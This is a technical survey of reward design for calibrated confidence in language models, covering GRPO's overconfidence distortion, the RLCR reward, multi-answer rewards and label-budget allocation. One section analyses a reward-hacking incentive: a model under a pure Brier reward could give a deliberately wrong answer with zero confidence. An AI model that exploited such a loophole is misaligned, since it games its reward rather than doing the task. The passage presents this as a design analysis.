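Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, follow this principle with the log score. They ask the model for a whole percentage from 1 to 99 and assign a reward of log 0.01, or −4.61, to any badly formatted response. This is the lowest reward a valid number can receive. Each trained model failed to give a valid number in at most one of 5,608 test responses.

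A separate penalty for bad format also works. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that such a penalty doesn't change the optimum if at least one policy gets the best possible score and always follows the format. That policy incurs no penalty, so no other policy can get a higher total reward, and any policy that matches its total must also have the best score and no penalty. The proof covers only the optimum, and the penalty still affects the updates during training.

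To avoid infinite losses under the log score, developers often set a minimum reward. Ye and colleagues show that the score is then no longer proper. Suppose the minimum is log 0.01 and the true rate is 0.98. Reporting 98% gives an average reward of −0.098, but reporting 100% gives −0.092, because the minimum limits the penalty for being wrong. Restricting reports to the range from 1% to 99%, as Bereket and Leskovec do, keeps honest reporting optimal for every true rate within that range.

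### Why the best policy always writes the same number

A model that samples its responses could state 0.5 half the time and 0.9 half the time, for a correct average of 0.7. Varying the stated probability like this is never optimal under a strictly proper score.

Let P be the number that the model writes, which varies from response to response. For the Brier reward, the expected value is

−E[(P − Y)²] = −(E[P] − q)² − Var(P) − q(1 − q).

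The last term is the noise floor. The other two are zero only if the average report is q and the reports don't vary. The policy that alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 loses 0.04 to the variance term, as much as a policy that always writes 0.9. With other scores, too, a policy maximizes its expected reward only by always writing q, because its expected reward is a weighted average of the expected rewards of the numbers it writes, and q alone has the highest expected reward.

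The variance term also means that averaging several reports from an imperfectly trained model improves its expected Brier score. Damani and colleagues sampled several analyses of the same answer and averaged the confidences, which improved the score only modestly. Their model usually gave similar confidences each time, so there was little variance to remove.

During training, however, some variation is necessary. If all responses to an item contain the same number, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the item, even if the number is wrong.

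### How GRPO turns 0.7 into near-certainty

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models to reason. It follows the five steps above but also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing puts easy and hard questions on a common scale, but it also destroys the calibration that the proper score is meant to provide.

Take an item with a rate of 0.7. Half the responses report 0.7 and half report 0.9, and the reward is the Brier reward:

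| | Judgment 1 (probability 0.7) | Judgment 0 (probability 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Plain advantage of 0.7 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Plain advantage of 0.9 | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
| Divided advantage of 0.7 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Divided advantage of 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

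The report of 0.9 gets the higher reward more often, but when it gets the lower one, the gap is four times as large. The plain advantage keeps the size of the gap, so on average it favours 0.7. Division turns every advantage into plus or minus 1, so only how often each report gets the higher reward matters, and 0.9 does so with probability 0.7. The same thing then happens between 0.9 and 0.95, so the reports keep rising.

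Ye and colleagues derive where the divided update points in a large group. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the rewards when the judgment is 1 and 0. The update moves the reports as if the true rate were

(q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀),

apart from a small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero. In the example this is 17.5 / (17.5 + 1.9) = 0.90.

The formula simplifies when all the reports are close to some value p. A small change in the report then changes the two possible rewards in the ratio p to 1 − p, by the same slope condition that every proper score satisfies. So σ₀/σ₁ = p/(1 − p), and

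odds of the false target = odds of q × odds of p,

where the odds of a probability are the probability divided by one minus itself. A model that has already learned to report 0.7 gets a target with odds of (7/3)² = 5.4, or 0.84. Once it reports 0.84, the target is 0.93. For any rate above 0.5 the target is higher than the current report, so the reports stop only at the top of the allowed scale, and for rates below 0.5 they fall to the bottom. Because the slope condition holds for every smooth proper score, switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't help.

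Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern in an artificial dataset. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random rate between 0 and 1, and drew one answer per question at its category's rate. For each category, their model learned only how often to output each of the 99 values from 0.01 to 0.99, with the log score as the reward. With GRPO, the model learned to state 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every other category. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, it learned the rates.

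The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real biological data. The data came from a study that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down about 2,000 genes one at a time and measured how each change affected the activity of other genes. The model had to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given group of marker genes. It trained on one yes-or-no result for each combination of gene and marker group, giving four responses per combination, and was tested on genes it had not seen in training.

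| Method | ECE, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | ECE, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy is nearly the same for all four methods, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the problem. The ECE of 0.239 is about what complete overconfidence should produce. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above 0.5 average 0.75, so a report of 0.99 is off by 0.24 on average.

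GRPO also ranked items slightly worse. In the CRISPR task, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item got a higher report than a randomly chosen negative one was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the other methods. If a model reports 0.99 both for items with a rate of 0.6 and for items with a rate of 0.9, no later correction can restore the difference.

The CRISPR comparison is slightly unfair to GRPO. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec kept the version with the best validation reward, which came in epoch 15 of 16. GRPO's validation reward had started to fall early, but they used the same epoch for it because they wanted to see where it would end up. Stopping GRPO earlier would have limited the damage. The late peak for the other methods is encouraging, since it means that 15 passes over single judgments didn't cause the memorisation that direct training is prone to.

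They also tested whether clipping causes poor calibration. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of responses and clip them to keep the model from changing too fast. Clipping also biases the gradient, but in the artificial task even a very tight limit left the ECE at 0.008 or below for every method except ordinary GRPO.

The distortion can also make the target less extreme than the truth. If the rate is 0.7 but the reports are all close to 0.3, the false target is 0.5. With two outcomes this is temporary, because the target rises with the reports. Ye and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, the division can sharpen the target, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. When they trained a forecasting model, the division made its reports too extreme. It worsened both the Brier and log scores, whichever of the two was used as the reward, but the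 model picked the right outcome about as often as it did without the division. Murphy's decomposition showed that most of the damage was to reliability rather than resolution.

Leaving out the division fixes this and has no downside. Liu and colleagues had already proposed leaving it out in 2025 because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Damani and colleagues also left it out.

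### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

So far the model has judged items it can't change, but often it has to write an answer and state its confidence in it. The judgment is whether the answer is correct, and the rate q is the probability that it is. Because the model now influences q through its choice of answer, a proper score alone gives it a bad incentive. An honest confidence gets −q(1 − q) on average under the Brier reward, which is highest when q is 0 or 1. The easiest way to get the highest reward is to write an answer that is certainly wrong and give it a confidence of zero.

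Damani and colleagues add a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence, their reward is

c − (p − c)².

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For any given answer, the best confidence is still q, because the added term doesn't depend on p. With that confidence, the expected reward is

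q − q(1 − q) = q².

This grows with q, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and to state its true probability.

The log score doesn't work in place of the Brier score. The expected reward is then q minus the entropy H(q), which is negative for many honest answers:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with the Brier score | Expected reward with the log score |
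|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a lower expected reward than a deliberately wrong one. A larger reward for correctness reduces the problem but can't remove it. Even if a correct answer earns 5, a deliberately wrong answer is still better than one with less than about a 2% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that some finite reward is large enough whenever the proper score is bounded. For the Brier score, the smallest reward that works is 1. If a correct answer earned only 0.5, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.06, and a deliberately wrong answer would again be better.

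None of this applies to a model that predicts votes on two given answers. It can't make the vote easier to predict, so a proper scoring rule is enough as its reward.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two different paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They compared RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers. They also trained a second model of the same size directly, with the log loss, to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. The test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, as well as six other datasets of trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

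| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Brier score, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and removed almost all of the calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, which is still large but less than half that of ordinary training. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Giving the ordinarily trained model the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

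The second model came close to RLCR and did better in mathematics. After training on 15,000 maths problems, both had an ECE of 0.10, but the second model had a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.17 for RLCR, because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result fits the general case for direct training. However, using a second model means that developers have to train and run two large models. A model trained with RLCR can also explain its confidence in words, although Bereket and Leskovec warn that a calibrated number doesn't prove that the reasoning before it is sound.

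The explanations for the maths problems were mostly generic. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 analyses written by a stronger model. The Brier score fell to 0.14, but accuracy on other kinds of question also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model lost some of what it had learned before.

Each of these questions has a single correct answer, so the experiments show that rewards can teach a model how often its own answers are right. The CRISPR study is closer to predicting a rate for a given item.

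### Several answers, each with a probability

A model trained with RLCR gives only one answer and one confidence per response. When Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers to the same question and added up their confidences, the total was often above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, even though only one answer could be right.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, have the model write several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who coughs up blood, it might list tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. With K answers, the reward is

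(number of correct answers) − (1/K) Σ (p_i − c_i)²,

where p_i is the confidence in answer i and c_i is 1 if that answer is correct. A format reward requires the answers to be different and, if only one can be correct, the confidences to add up to at most 1. With K = 1 this is the RLCR reward.

On a dataset of medical diagnoses in which several can be correct, Puri and colleagues compared one response containing three answers with three separate responses from a model trained on single answers:

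| | Three separate responses | One response with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses per patient | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Tokens written | 1,378 | 510 |
| Accuracy of a single chosen answer | 55% | 43% |

The single-answer model tends to repeat the same diagnosis across its three responses. The multiple-answer model covers more possibilities with less text, but its first answer is right less often. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, however, its first answer was right 19% of the time, compared with 17% for the single-answer model.

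The extension is useful when people answer in their own words and no list of possible answers exists in advance. It adds nothing for a vote between two given answers, because a report of 0.7 for B already implies 0.3 for A.

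## How many judgments to collect, and how many per item

A developer with a budget for 50,000 judgments could collect one on each of 50,000 items or ten on each of 5,000. One judgment per item is usually the better choice.

### The budget formula

The simplest case is estimating the average preference rate over all items. Suppose we buy N judgments, k per item, so they cover N/k randomly chosen items. The fraction of 1s on an item differs from the overall average for two reasons. The item has its own rate, which varies between items with variance Var(q), and its k judgments are a small sample, which adds a variance of q(1 − q)/k. The total variance of an item's fraction is therefore

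Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/k.

Averaging over N/k independent items divides this by N/k, so the variance of the estimated average is

(k·Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]) / N.

Only the first term depends on k, and it grows with k. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(q) is 1/12 and E[q(1 − q)] is 1/6. For 50,000 judgments this gives:

| Judgments per item | Items | Standard error of the average rate |
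|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.0026 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.0045 |

Ten votes per item double the standard error. We could get the same precision from 12,500 single votes, a quarter of the budget.

The loss depends on how much the rates vary across items. If every item has a rate of 0.5, Var(q) is zero and the choice of k makes no difference. If every rate is 0 or 1, a second vote on an item always repeats the first, so paying for it adds no information.

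The formula treats new items as free. If a new item costs as much as c judgments, each item with its k votes costs c + k, and the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

k = √(c × E[q(1 − q)] / Var(q)).

If the rates are evenly spread, the best number of votes per item is √(2c), where c is the cost of a new item divided by the cost of one vote. If the result is below 1, one vote is best. Another pair of chatbot answers costs almost nothing to generate, so one vote per pair is best. A new chemical compound might cost as much as eight runs of the assay that tests it, in which case four runs per compound would be best.

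### Why training usually follows the same logic

A model estimates many averages, one for each group of items that it treats alike. The formula applies within each group, where Var(q) is the variance of the rates in that group. In the earlier example of lopsided and divisive questions, if a model can't separate the two kinds, its estimate has a variance of 0.21/N with one vote per item and 0.57/N with ten. If it separates them perfectly, the rates don't vary within either group, so repeated votes don't reduce its precision.

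The model needs many different items to learn which features matter. Suppose one item in a thousand contains a poem, and we can collect 50,000 votes. With one vote per item, the training set contains 50 poems. With ten votes per item, it contains five, and anything else those five have in common could look like an effect of poetry. If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average rate for poems is 0.07 with one vote per item and 0.14 with ten.

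The loss is greater when the rate depends on many features. Under the smoothness assumption from earlier, a model that averages the judgments of the most similar items gains about as much from ten votes on one item as from one vote on each of ten close neighbours, as long as it would have averaged at least ten votes anyway. The best number to average is of order N^(2/(2 + d)) for N judgments and d features. Ignoring constant factors, with 50,000 judgments that is about 1,400 votes for one feature but only 6 for ten. With many features, extra votes on one item therefore soon make the estimate for that item more precise without improving estimates elsewhere.

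Recent experiments on different tasks also favor spreading judgments across items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated fixed budgets of votes on held-out data from annotation projects in which several people label each item. In all 15 settings, spreading the votes evenly worked better than concentrating them on some items, and the difference was significant in 14. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search models on a fixed number of relevance labels. One label for every query gave better rankings than two, three or four labels each for a proportionally smaller set of queries. Those labels came from a language model, and the goal was a good ranking rather than accurate probabilities.

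### When repeated judgments are worth buying

Sometimes there are no more items to label. A hospital may have only 2,000 scans of a rare condition, so any judgment after the first 2,000 has to be a repeat. Repeats still help, but by less each time. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, the first extra vote on an item lowered the log loss by 0.58 on one set of conversations labelled for emotion, and the second lowered it by 0.22. On two other sets, the second extra vote also helped only about a third as much as the first.

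Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how repeats affect training. The data were 2,179 training items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. Kohli trained a small language model on the fractions from a random subset of the votes, then compared its predictions on new items with the full human split. The last column shows how well the model's uncertainty tracked human disagreement from item to item, with 1 for a perfect correlation:

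| Votes behind each training label | KL divergence from the human split | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100, reduced to the majority verdict | 0.232 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.65 |

In Kohli's experiments, three votes per item kept as fractions worked far better than a hundred reduced to a single verdict. Increasing the votes from ten to a hundred lowered the divergence by only 0.009, and adding a small constant to each count before computing the fractions achieved almost the same improvement with just ten votes. Identifying the items people disagree on takes more votes, about 20 to 50 per item. Kohli kept the set of items fixed and never tested a single vote per item, so these figures show how much repeated votes help when items are scarce, but not how to divide a budget between more items and more votes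 per item.

With several votes per item, we also have to choose how to present them to the model. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, used CIFAR-10H, whose photographs have about 50 labels each, to compare training on the vote fractions with showing the model a different individual vote in each epoch. The two methods have the same expected loss. With five votes per image, rotating through the votes gave a log loss of 0.565 on new images, compared with 0.586 for the fractions, but this advantage is small and comes from only five pairs of runs. With the full set of votes, the two methods performed equally well.

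Their other experiment shows that single votes are risky when there are few items. The log loss was 0.503 when they drew a fresh vote for each image in every epoch. It rose to 0.546 when they kept each vote for 5 epochs, 0.605 for 10 and 0.669 for 50. The model trained for 200 epochs on only 8,000 images, long enough to memorise any label that stayed the same. With only one vote per image, the labels never change, so early stopping matters even more.

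Measuring disagreement also requires more than one judgment per item, as the X-ray example showed. *More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that multiple labels are crucial for analysing label uncertainty. Only a sample of items needs them, so a developer with 50,000 votes could label 48,000 items once and use the other 2,000 votes to label a random subset a second time.

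### Unreliable workers

People who buy labels often collect three to five per item and take the majority, to guard against careless workers. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) showed that this is often a poor use of the money. The paper assumes that each item has one true label and that each worker's error rate depends only on that label.

Their method can estimate a worker's reliability even if no two workers label the same item:

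1. Train a model on the raw labels.
2. Treat the model's predictions as the truth, and count how often each worker's labels match them.
3. Train again, weighting each possible label by the probability that it is correct, given who supplied the label. If a worker is right 90% of the time and both labels are equally common, a label of 1 from that worker counts as 90% of a 1 and 10% of a 0.

This works because a model that learns from thousands of workers can't easily reproduce one worker's random errors. It would fail with a model that had memorised its labels, because that model's predictions would match every worker's labels. Each worker must also label enough items for the count to be informative.

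Khetan and colleagues proved a bound on how much the trained model's error rate exceeds the best achievable one. For N labels in total and r labels per item, the bound is proportional to

√(r/N) / (1 − 2β),

where β is the average weight that step 3 places on the wrong label. More labels per item reduce β but raise √r. With workers who are right 90% of the time and plenty of data, the factor √r/(1 − 2β) is 1.56 for one label per item and 1.93 for three, so single labels are better. For workers who are right 70% of the time, it is 6.25 for one label and 4.67 for three. The two strategies break even at about 82.5%.

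This threshold comes from an upper bound, and single labels did well far below it in experiments. Khetan and colleagues simulated workers labeling CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. About 20% of the workers were always right and the rest guessed at random, so their average accuracy was 28%. With a fixed budget, the researchers' method still did best with one label per image. A standard method, which estimates reliability only from disagreements between workers, did better with five labels per image than with one. Single labels also worked best on ImageNet with simulated workers and on MS-COCO photographs with labels from real people.

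The assumption of one true label can distort probabilities for preferences. If 30% of people consistently prefer shorter answers, their votes will often disagree with a model that has learned the majority's taste. The method would discount their votes as unreliable, pushing a correct probability of 0.7 towards 1. A safer use of the idea is to look for people who click at random. They vote for B about as often when the model gives it a probability of 0.95 as when it gives it 0.05, which few people with real preferences would do.

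The case for repeated labels with poor workers also assumes that each item has a true label. The majority of three workers who are each right 70% of the time is correct 78% of the time, so repeats bring us closer to that label. If we want the rate itself, random clicking is part of the judgment. Random clicking brings the items' rates closer together and raises E[q(1 − q)], so repeated votes lose less precision, but they are still never better than votes on new items when new items cost nothing extra.

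### An uneven budget

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, found an apparent exception. Their task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared 150,000 single labels with a mixture of 145,000 single labels and 500 items with ten labels each, at the same total cost. They tested on ChaosNLI items:

| Training data | KL divergence from the human split | Matches the majority of 100 new votes | Matches the original label |
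|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 single labels | 0.572 | 57.8% | 62.8% |
| Mixture, shuffled together | 0.370 | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| Mixture, with the 500 items last | 0.216 | 64.6% | 63.8% |

Using 3% of the labeling budget for repeats cut the divergence by more than half. But the comparison changed the source of the labels as well as the number per item. The 500 items with repeated labels came from ChaosNLI, like the test items, while the single labels came from older datasets. Most labels in those datasets are what the sentence's writer was asked to aim for, rather than a random reader's judgment. The 500 items therefore trained the model on random readers' judgments of borderline cases, which is what the test measured. Agreement rose by almost seven points with the new votes but by only one point with the original labels.

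Much of the gain also came from correcting overconfidence. In a related experiment on a larger training set, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a model trained on single labels until its average uncertainty matched that of people. This lowered the divergence from 0.799 to 0.324, about three quarters of the reduction they got by adding the ten-label items, which lowered it to 0.180.

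A smaller experiment compares the two allocations more directly. With 1,000 labels in total, 500 items with two labels each gave a divergence of 0.453, and 1,000 items with one label each gave 0.467. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was up to 0.02. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that repeated labels are better in general, since models benefit from diverse examples. The stronger lesson is to spend part of the budget on votes from the target population about the kind of items the model will face, and to train on them last.

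### Fifty thousand single votes against ten votes each

Li and colleagues compared two sets of votes for training language models to judge pairs of chatbot answers. One set had 50,000 pairs with one vote each, and the other had 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The prompts came from JudgeLM, a public collection with answers from 11 open models. They trained on the single-vote pairs with GRPO, using either the Brier score or the log score as the reward. They used the ten-vote pairs for supervised training, teaching the model to write the fraction of votes for answer B as text.

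For comparison, they also applied temperature scaling to the untrained model's preference for the letter A or B. The test used 1,000 other pairs with ten votes each. The table shows the average squared difference between the report and the ten-vote fraction, and how often the model's verdict matched the majority of the ten:

| Method | Squared error, Gemma-2-9B | Squared error, Qwen-2.5-7B | Verdict matches, Gemma | Verdict matches, Qwen |
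|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 0.1255 | 0.1823 | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Untrained, temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.1173 | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Supervised, 5,000 × 10 | 0.0972 | 0.1143 | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| Supervised with written reasoning, 5,000 × 10 | 0.1033 | 0.1033 | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| Log reward, 50,000 × 1 | 0.0934 | 0.1192 | 85.5% | 82.4% |
| Brier reward, 50,000 × 1 | 0.0764 | 0.0893 | 87.1% | 85.8% |

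The Brier reward with single votes had the lowest error on both models. It also made the verdict depend less on which answer came first. When Li and colleagues swapped the two answers, the Gemma model kept its verdict on 89% of pairs, compared with 84% after supervised training and 73% before any training. The log reward had higher error than temperature scaling on both models, and higher error than either supervised model on Qwen.

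A ten-vote fraction is a noisy measure of the rate, with a variance of q(1 − q)/10, which is at most 0.025. Subtracting that maximum from the best model's 0.0764 leaves 0.051, so even its typical error is large, at least 0.23. The noise is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Li and colleagues conclude that reward training on single votes makes better use of a budget, because a greater variety of prompts outweighs the noise in each label. However, the main comparison changes the training method along with the data. Supervised training on text gives credit only for the exact wording of the target, not for a close number. If an item has a rate of 0.95, ten votes are unanimous 60% of the time, so a model that learns to write the most common target for such items writes 1.0 instead of 0.95. Some of the supervised models' error may come from this effect rather than from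 having fewer items.

In a control experiment that separates the two explanations, Li and colleagues trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 ten-vote pairs. It became more accurate and better calibrated than the untrained model, but did worse than the model trained on 50,000 single votes. This is the study's best evidence for single votes, because both runs used the same model and reward. They ran the control on only one of the two models, though. Their reward training also made one pass over the data. If the control did too, it had a tenth as many updates, and the shorter training could explain some of the gap.

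The votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each vote, Li and colleagues had it play one of seven characters, such as a safety advocate, someone who values concision, or an everyday user. The everyday user had four times the weight of each other character. The target rate is thus the share of Gemini's answers across these roles. Real people may well disagree more than one model playing seven roles, which would make repeated votes less wasteful and the advantage of single votes smaller.

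It is also unclear whether they kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which drives reports towards 0 and 1. Their appendix calls the advantage an "estimate" without defining it. The results hint that they did keep the division. If a model reports only 0 or 1, its ECE equals its Brier score against majority verdicts, because both are its share of wrong verdicts. With the log reward, these two numbers were 0.1472 and 0.1474 on Qwen, and 0.1141 and 0.1173 on Gemma. Other patterns of reports could produce such a match by coincidence, and the gap is wider with the Brier reward (0.0879 and 0.0946 on Gemma). If the division did distort the reports, reward training without it might do better than the table suggests.

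### Tests on human votes

Li and colleagues also tested the trained models on PandaLM, which has about 1,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three human experts. The Gemma model trained with the Brier reward matched the majority verdict on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 72.5% for supervised training with reasoning and 66.5% for GPT-4. For Qwen, the Brier reward got 73.0% and supervised training with reasoning got 71.9%. With so few pairs, differences of about one point could easily be chance. Supervised training with reasoning was ahead on both models on a score that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, or tie), with 0.64 against 0.56 on Qwen. The test only measures verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the models' probabilities match the rates at which people vote.

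The other test compares the judges' average predictions with a human preference rate. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), visitors preferred Gemma 1.0 to its successor, Gemma 1.1, 43.4% of the time. The predictions of six judges, all based on Qwen, ranged from 31% to 74%. Training brought the predictions closer to the human figure, but the closest was 36.6%, almost seven points too low. The standard error of the human figure is under two points, too small to explain that gap. Learning the average judgment of Gemini's characters therefore doesn't fully transfer to real voters.

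Nobody appears to have repeated the main experiment by late 2026, though newer studies test its components separately. Gan and colleagues changed the training method but not the data, and saw little difference in accuracy. The budget simulations described earlier changed the allocation, and results were better with more items. These results make it more plausible that the variety of prompts explains much of Li and colleagues' result. A direct test would train on each set of votes with each method, for the same number of updates.

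### How many judgments in total

A model that has more to learn needs more judgments. Learning theory often measures how much a model has to learn by its VC dimension, V, the largest number of items to which a type of model can assign every possible combination of labels. For a linear classifier with d features and a constant, V is d + 1. The bound by Khetan and colleagues scales as √(V/N) for N judgments, so a model with twice the VC dimension needs about twice as many judgments to reach the same bound, and halving the bound takes four times as many. Such bounds hold for the worst case, and a project usually needs far less data than they imply.

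Medical statisticians have more practical formulas, because they often predict a yes-or-no outcome that each patient has only once. An old rule of thumb required ten events, such as deaths, for every parameter in the model. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018) proposed a replacement in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model*, based on how much the model is likely to overfit. The full method checks several requirements and takes the largest sample size. *Development and validation of a machine-learning model*, which predicts deaths among sepsis patients with kidney injury, applies three of them to 42 parameters and a death rate of 22%:

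- To estimate the overall rate to within 0.05, the study needs 265 patients.
- To limit overfitting, so that the estimated effects need to shrink by no more than 10%, it needs 932.
- To keep the average absolute error of the individual probabilities to 0.05, it needs 1,507.

The last requirement is the closest to item-level accuracy. Its formula is

N = exp((−0.508 + 0.259 log Φ + 0.504 log P − log E) / 0.544),

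where Φ is the overall rate (at most 0.5), P is the number of parameters and E is the average absolute error. For votes that split evenly overall, it gives roughly these numbers:

| Parameters | Average error of 0.05 | Average error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 590 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 26,700 |

The number of judgments needed grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, and halving the error takes about 3.6 times as many. Limiting overfitting takes more judgments when outcomes are rare or predictors are weak. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk*, on complications of pregnancy, plans for 118 parameters, an outcome rate of 7.6% and fairly weak predictors. The study needs 12,196 deliveries, or about 103 per parameter, compared with 36 per parameter in the sepsis study.

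These formulas assume logistic regression with the right form, and more flexible models need more data. *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques* (Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues, 2025) simulated outcomes based on two large sets of heart patients. Boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, needed two to three times the recommended sample to reach the target error, even when the simulated outcomes came from a boosting model. Random forests, which average many separately grown trees, missed the target even with 12 times the recommended sample. When the outcomes came from a process that matched none of the models, logistic regression needed 12 times the recommended sample.

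No such formula works for a fine-tuned language model. It has billions of parameters, but it has learned most of what it needs before it is trained on any votes. The number of votes needed depends on how much remains to be learned. The three-parameter correction for AI judges by Dadkhahi and colleagues needed fewer than 100 labelled pairs, while learning what a new population likes may take tens of thousands.

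A developer can estimate how many judgments are needed by comparing models trained on different amounts of the data. Suppose the Brier score on held-out judgments is 0.200 after training on 10,000 judgments and 0.195 after 20,000. If the excess over the best achievable score is proportional to 1/N, as it is for a well-specified model with a fixed number of parameters, the score will level off at 0.190. Another 20,000 judgments would then lower it by only 0.0025. For a flexible model, the excess usually falls more slowly, so the score may level off below 0.190 but need far more judgments to get there.

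## Evidence from forecasting events that happen once

Forecasters have long had to learn from single outcomes. Brier published his score for weather forecasts in 1950, and forecasters still face the same difficulty. Each day has only one outcome, so we can judge calibration only over a long record of forecasts.

This kind of calibration is possible even when events neither repeat nor follow a stable pattern. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who reveals one outcome per round, and shows how to make the average calibration error shrink towards zero. But *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that if no case ever appears twice, no test on a finite dataset can verify that a forecaster who doesn't randomise is calibrated on each case.

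On Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens serves as the traders' joint probability. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, recorded this price for 1,265 questions, each at a random date while the question was open. The prices had a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 0.043. With so few questions, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an ECE of about 0.025 by chance. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, measured a Brier score of 0.061 and an ECE of 0.055 for the average crowd forecast on 1,614 other questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus. The lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean the second crowd was better at forecasting, because its questions may have been easier or closer to being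 settled.

We can't rerun an election to collect more outcomes, the way we can ask more people to compare two chatbot answers. The probability of an event also depends on when the forecast is made. A bill might have a 40% chance of passing given the news in May and a 90% chance given the news in November, and both forecasts can be correct. Ye and colleagues therefore define the target as the probability given all the information available on the forecast date.

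Dai and colleagues use several people's forecasts of the same event as a substitute for repeated outcomes, although forecasts are opinions rather than outcomes. Their model outputs a distribution over the event's probability. Single outcomes determine only the distribution's mean, so the researchers fit its spread to the spread of the human forecasts. Forecast errors were larger for events with a wide predicted spread. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because distributions of this type tend to be widest when the mean is near 0.5, where even perfect forecasts have the worst Brier scores.

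### A 14-billion-parameter forecaster

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Each prompt contained news headlines from before the forecast date. The model reasoned in words, gave a probability p, and received a reward of −(p − Y)² for outcome Y. A response without a usable probability received the worst possible reward, −1, in training. On the test, it counted as a forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25.

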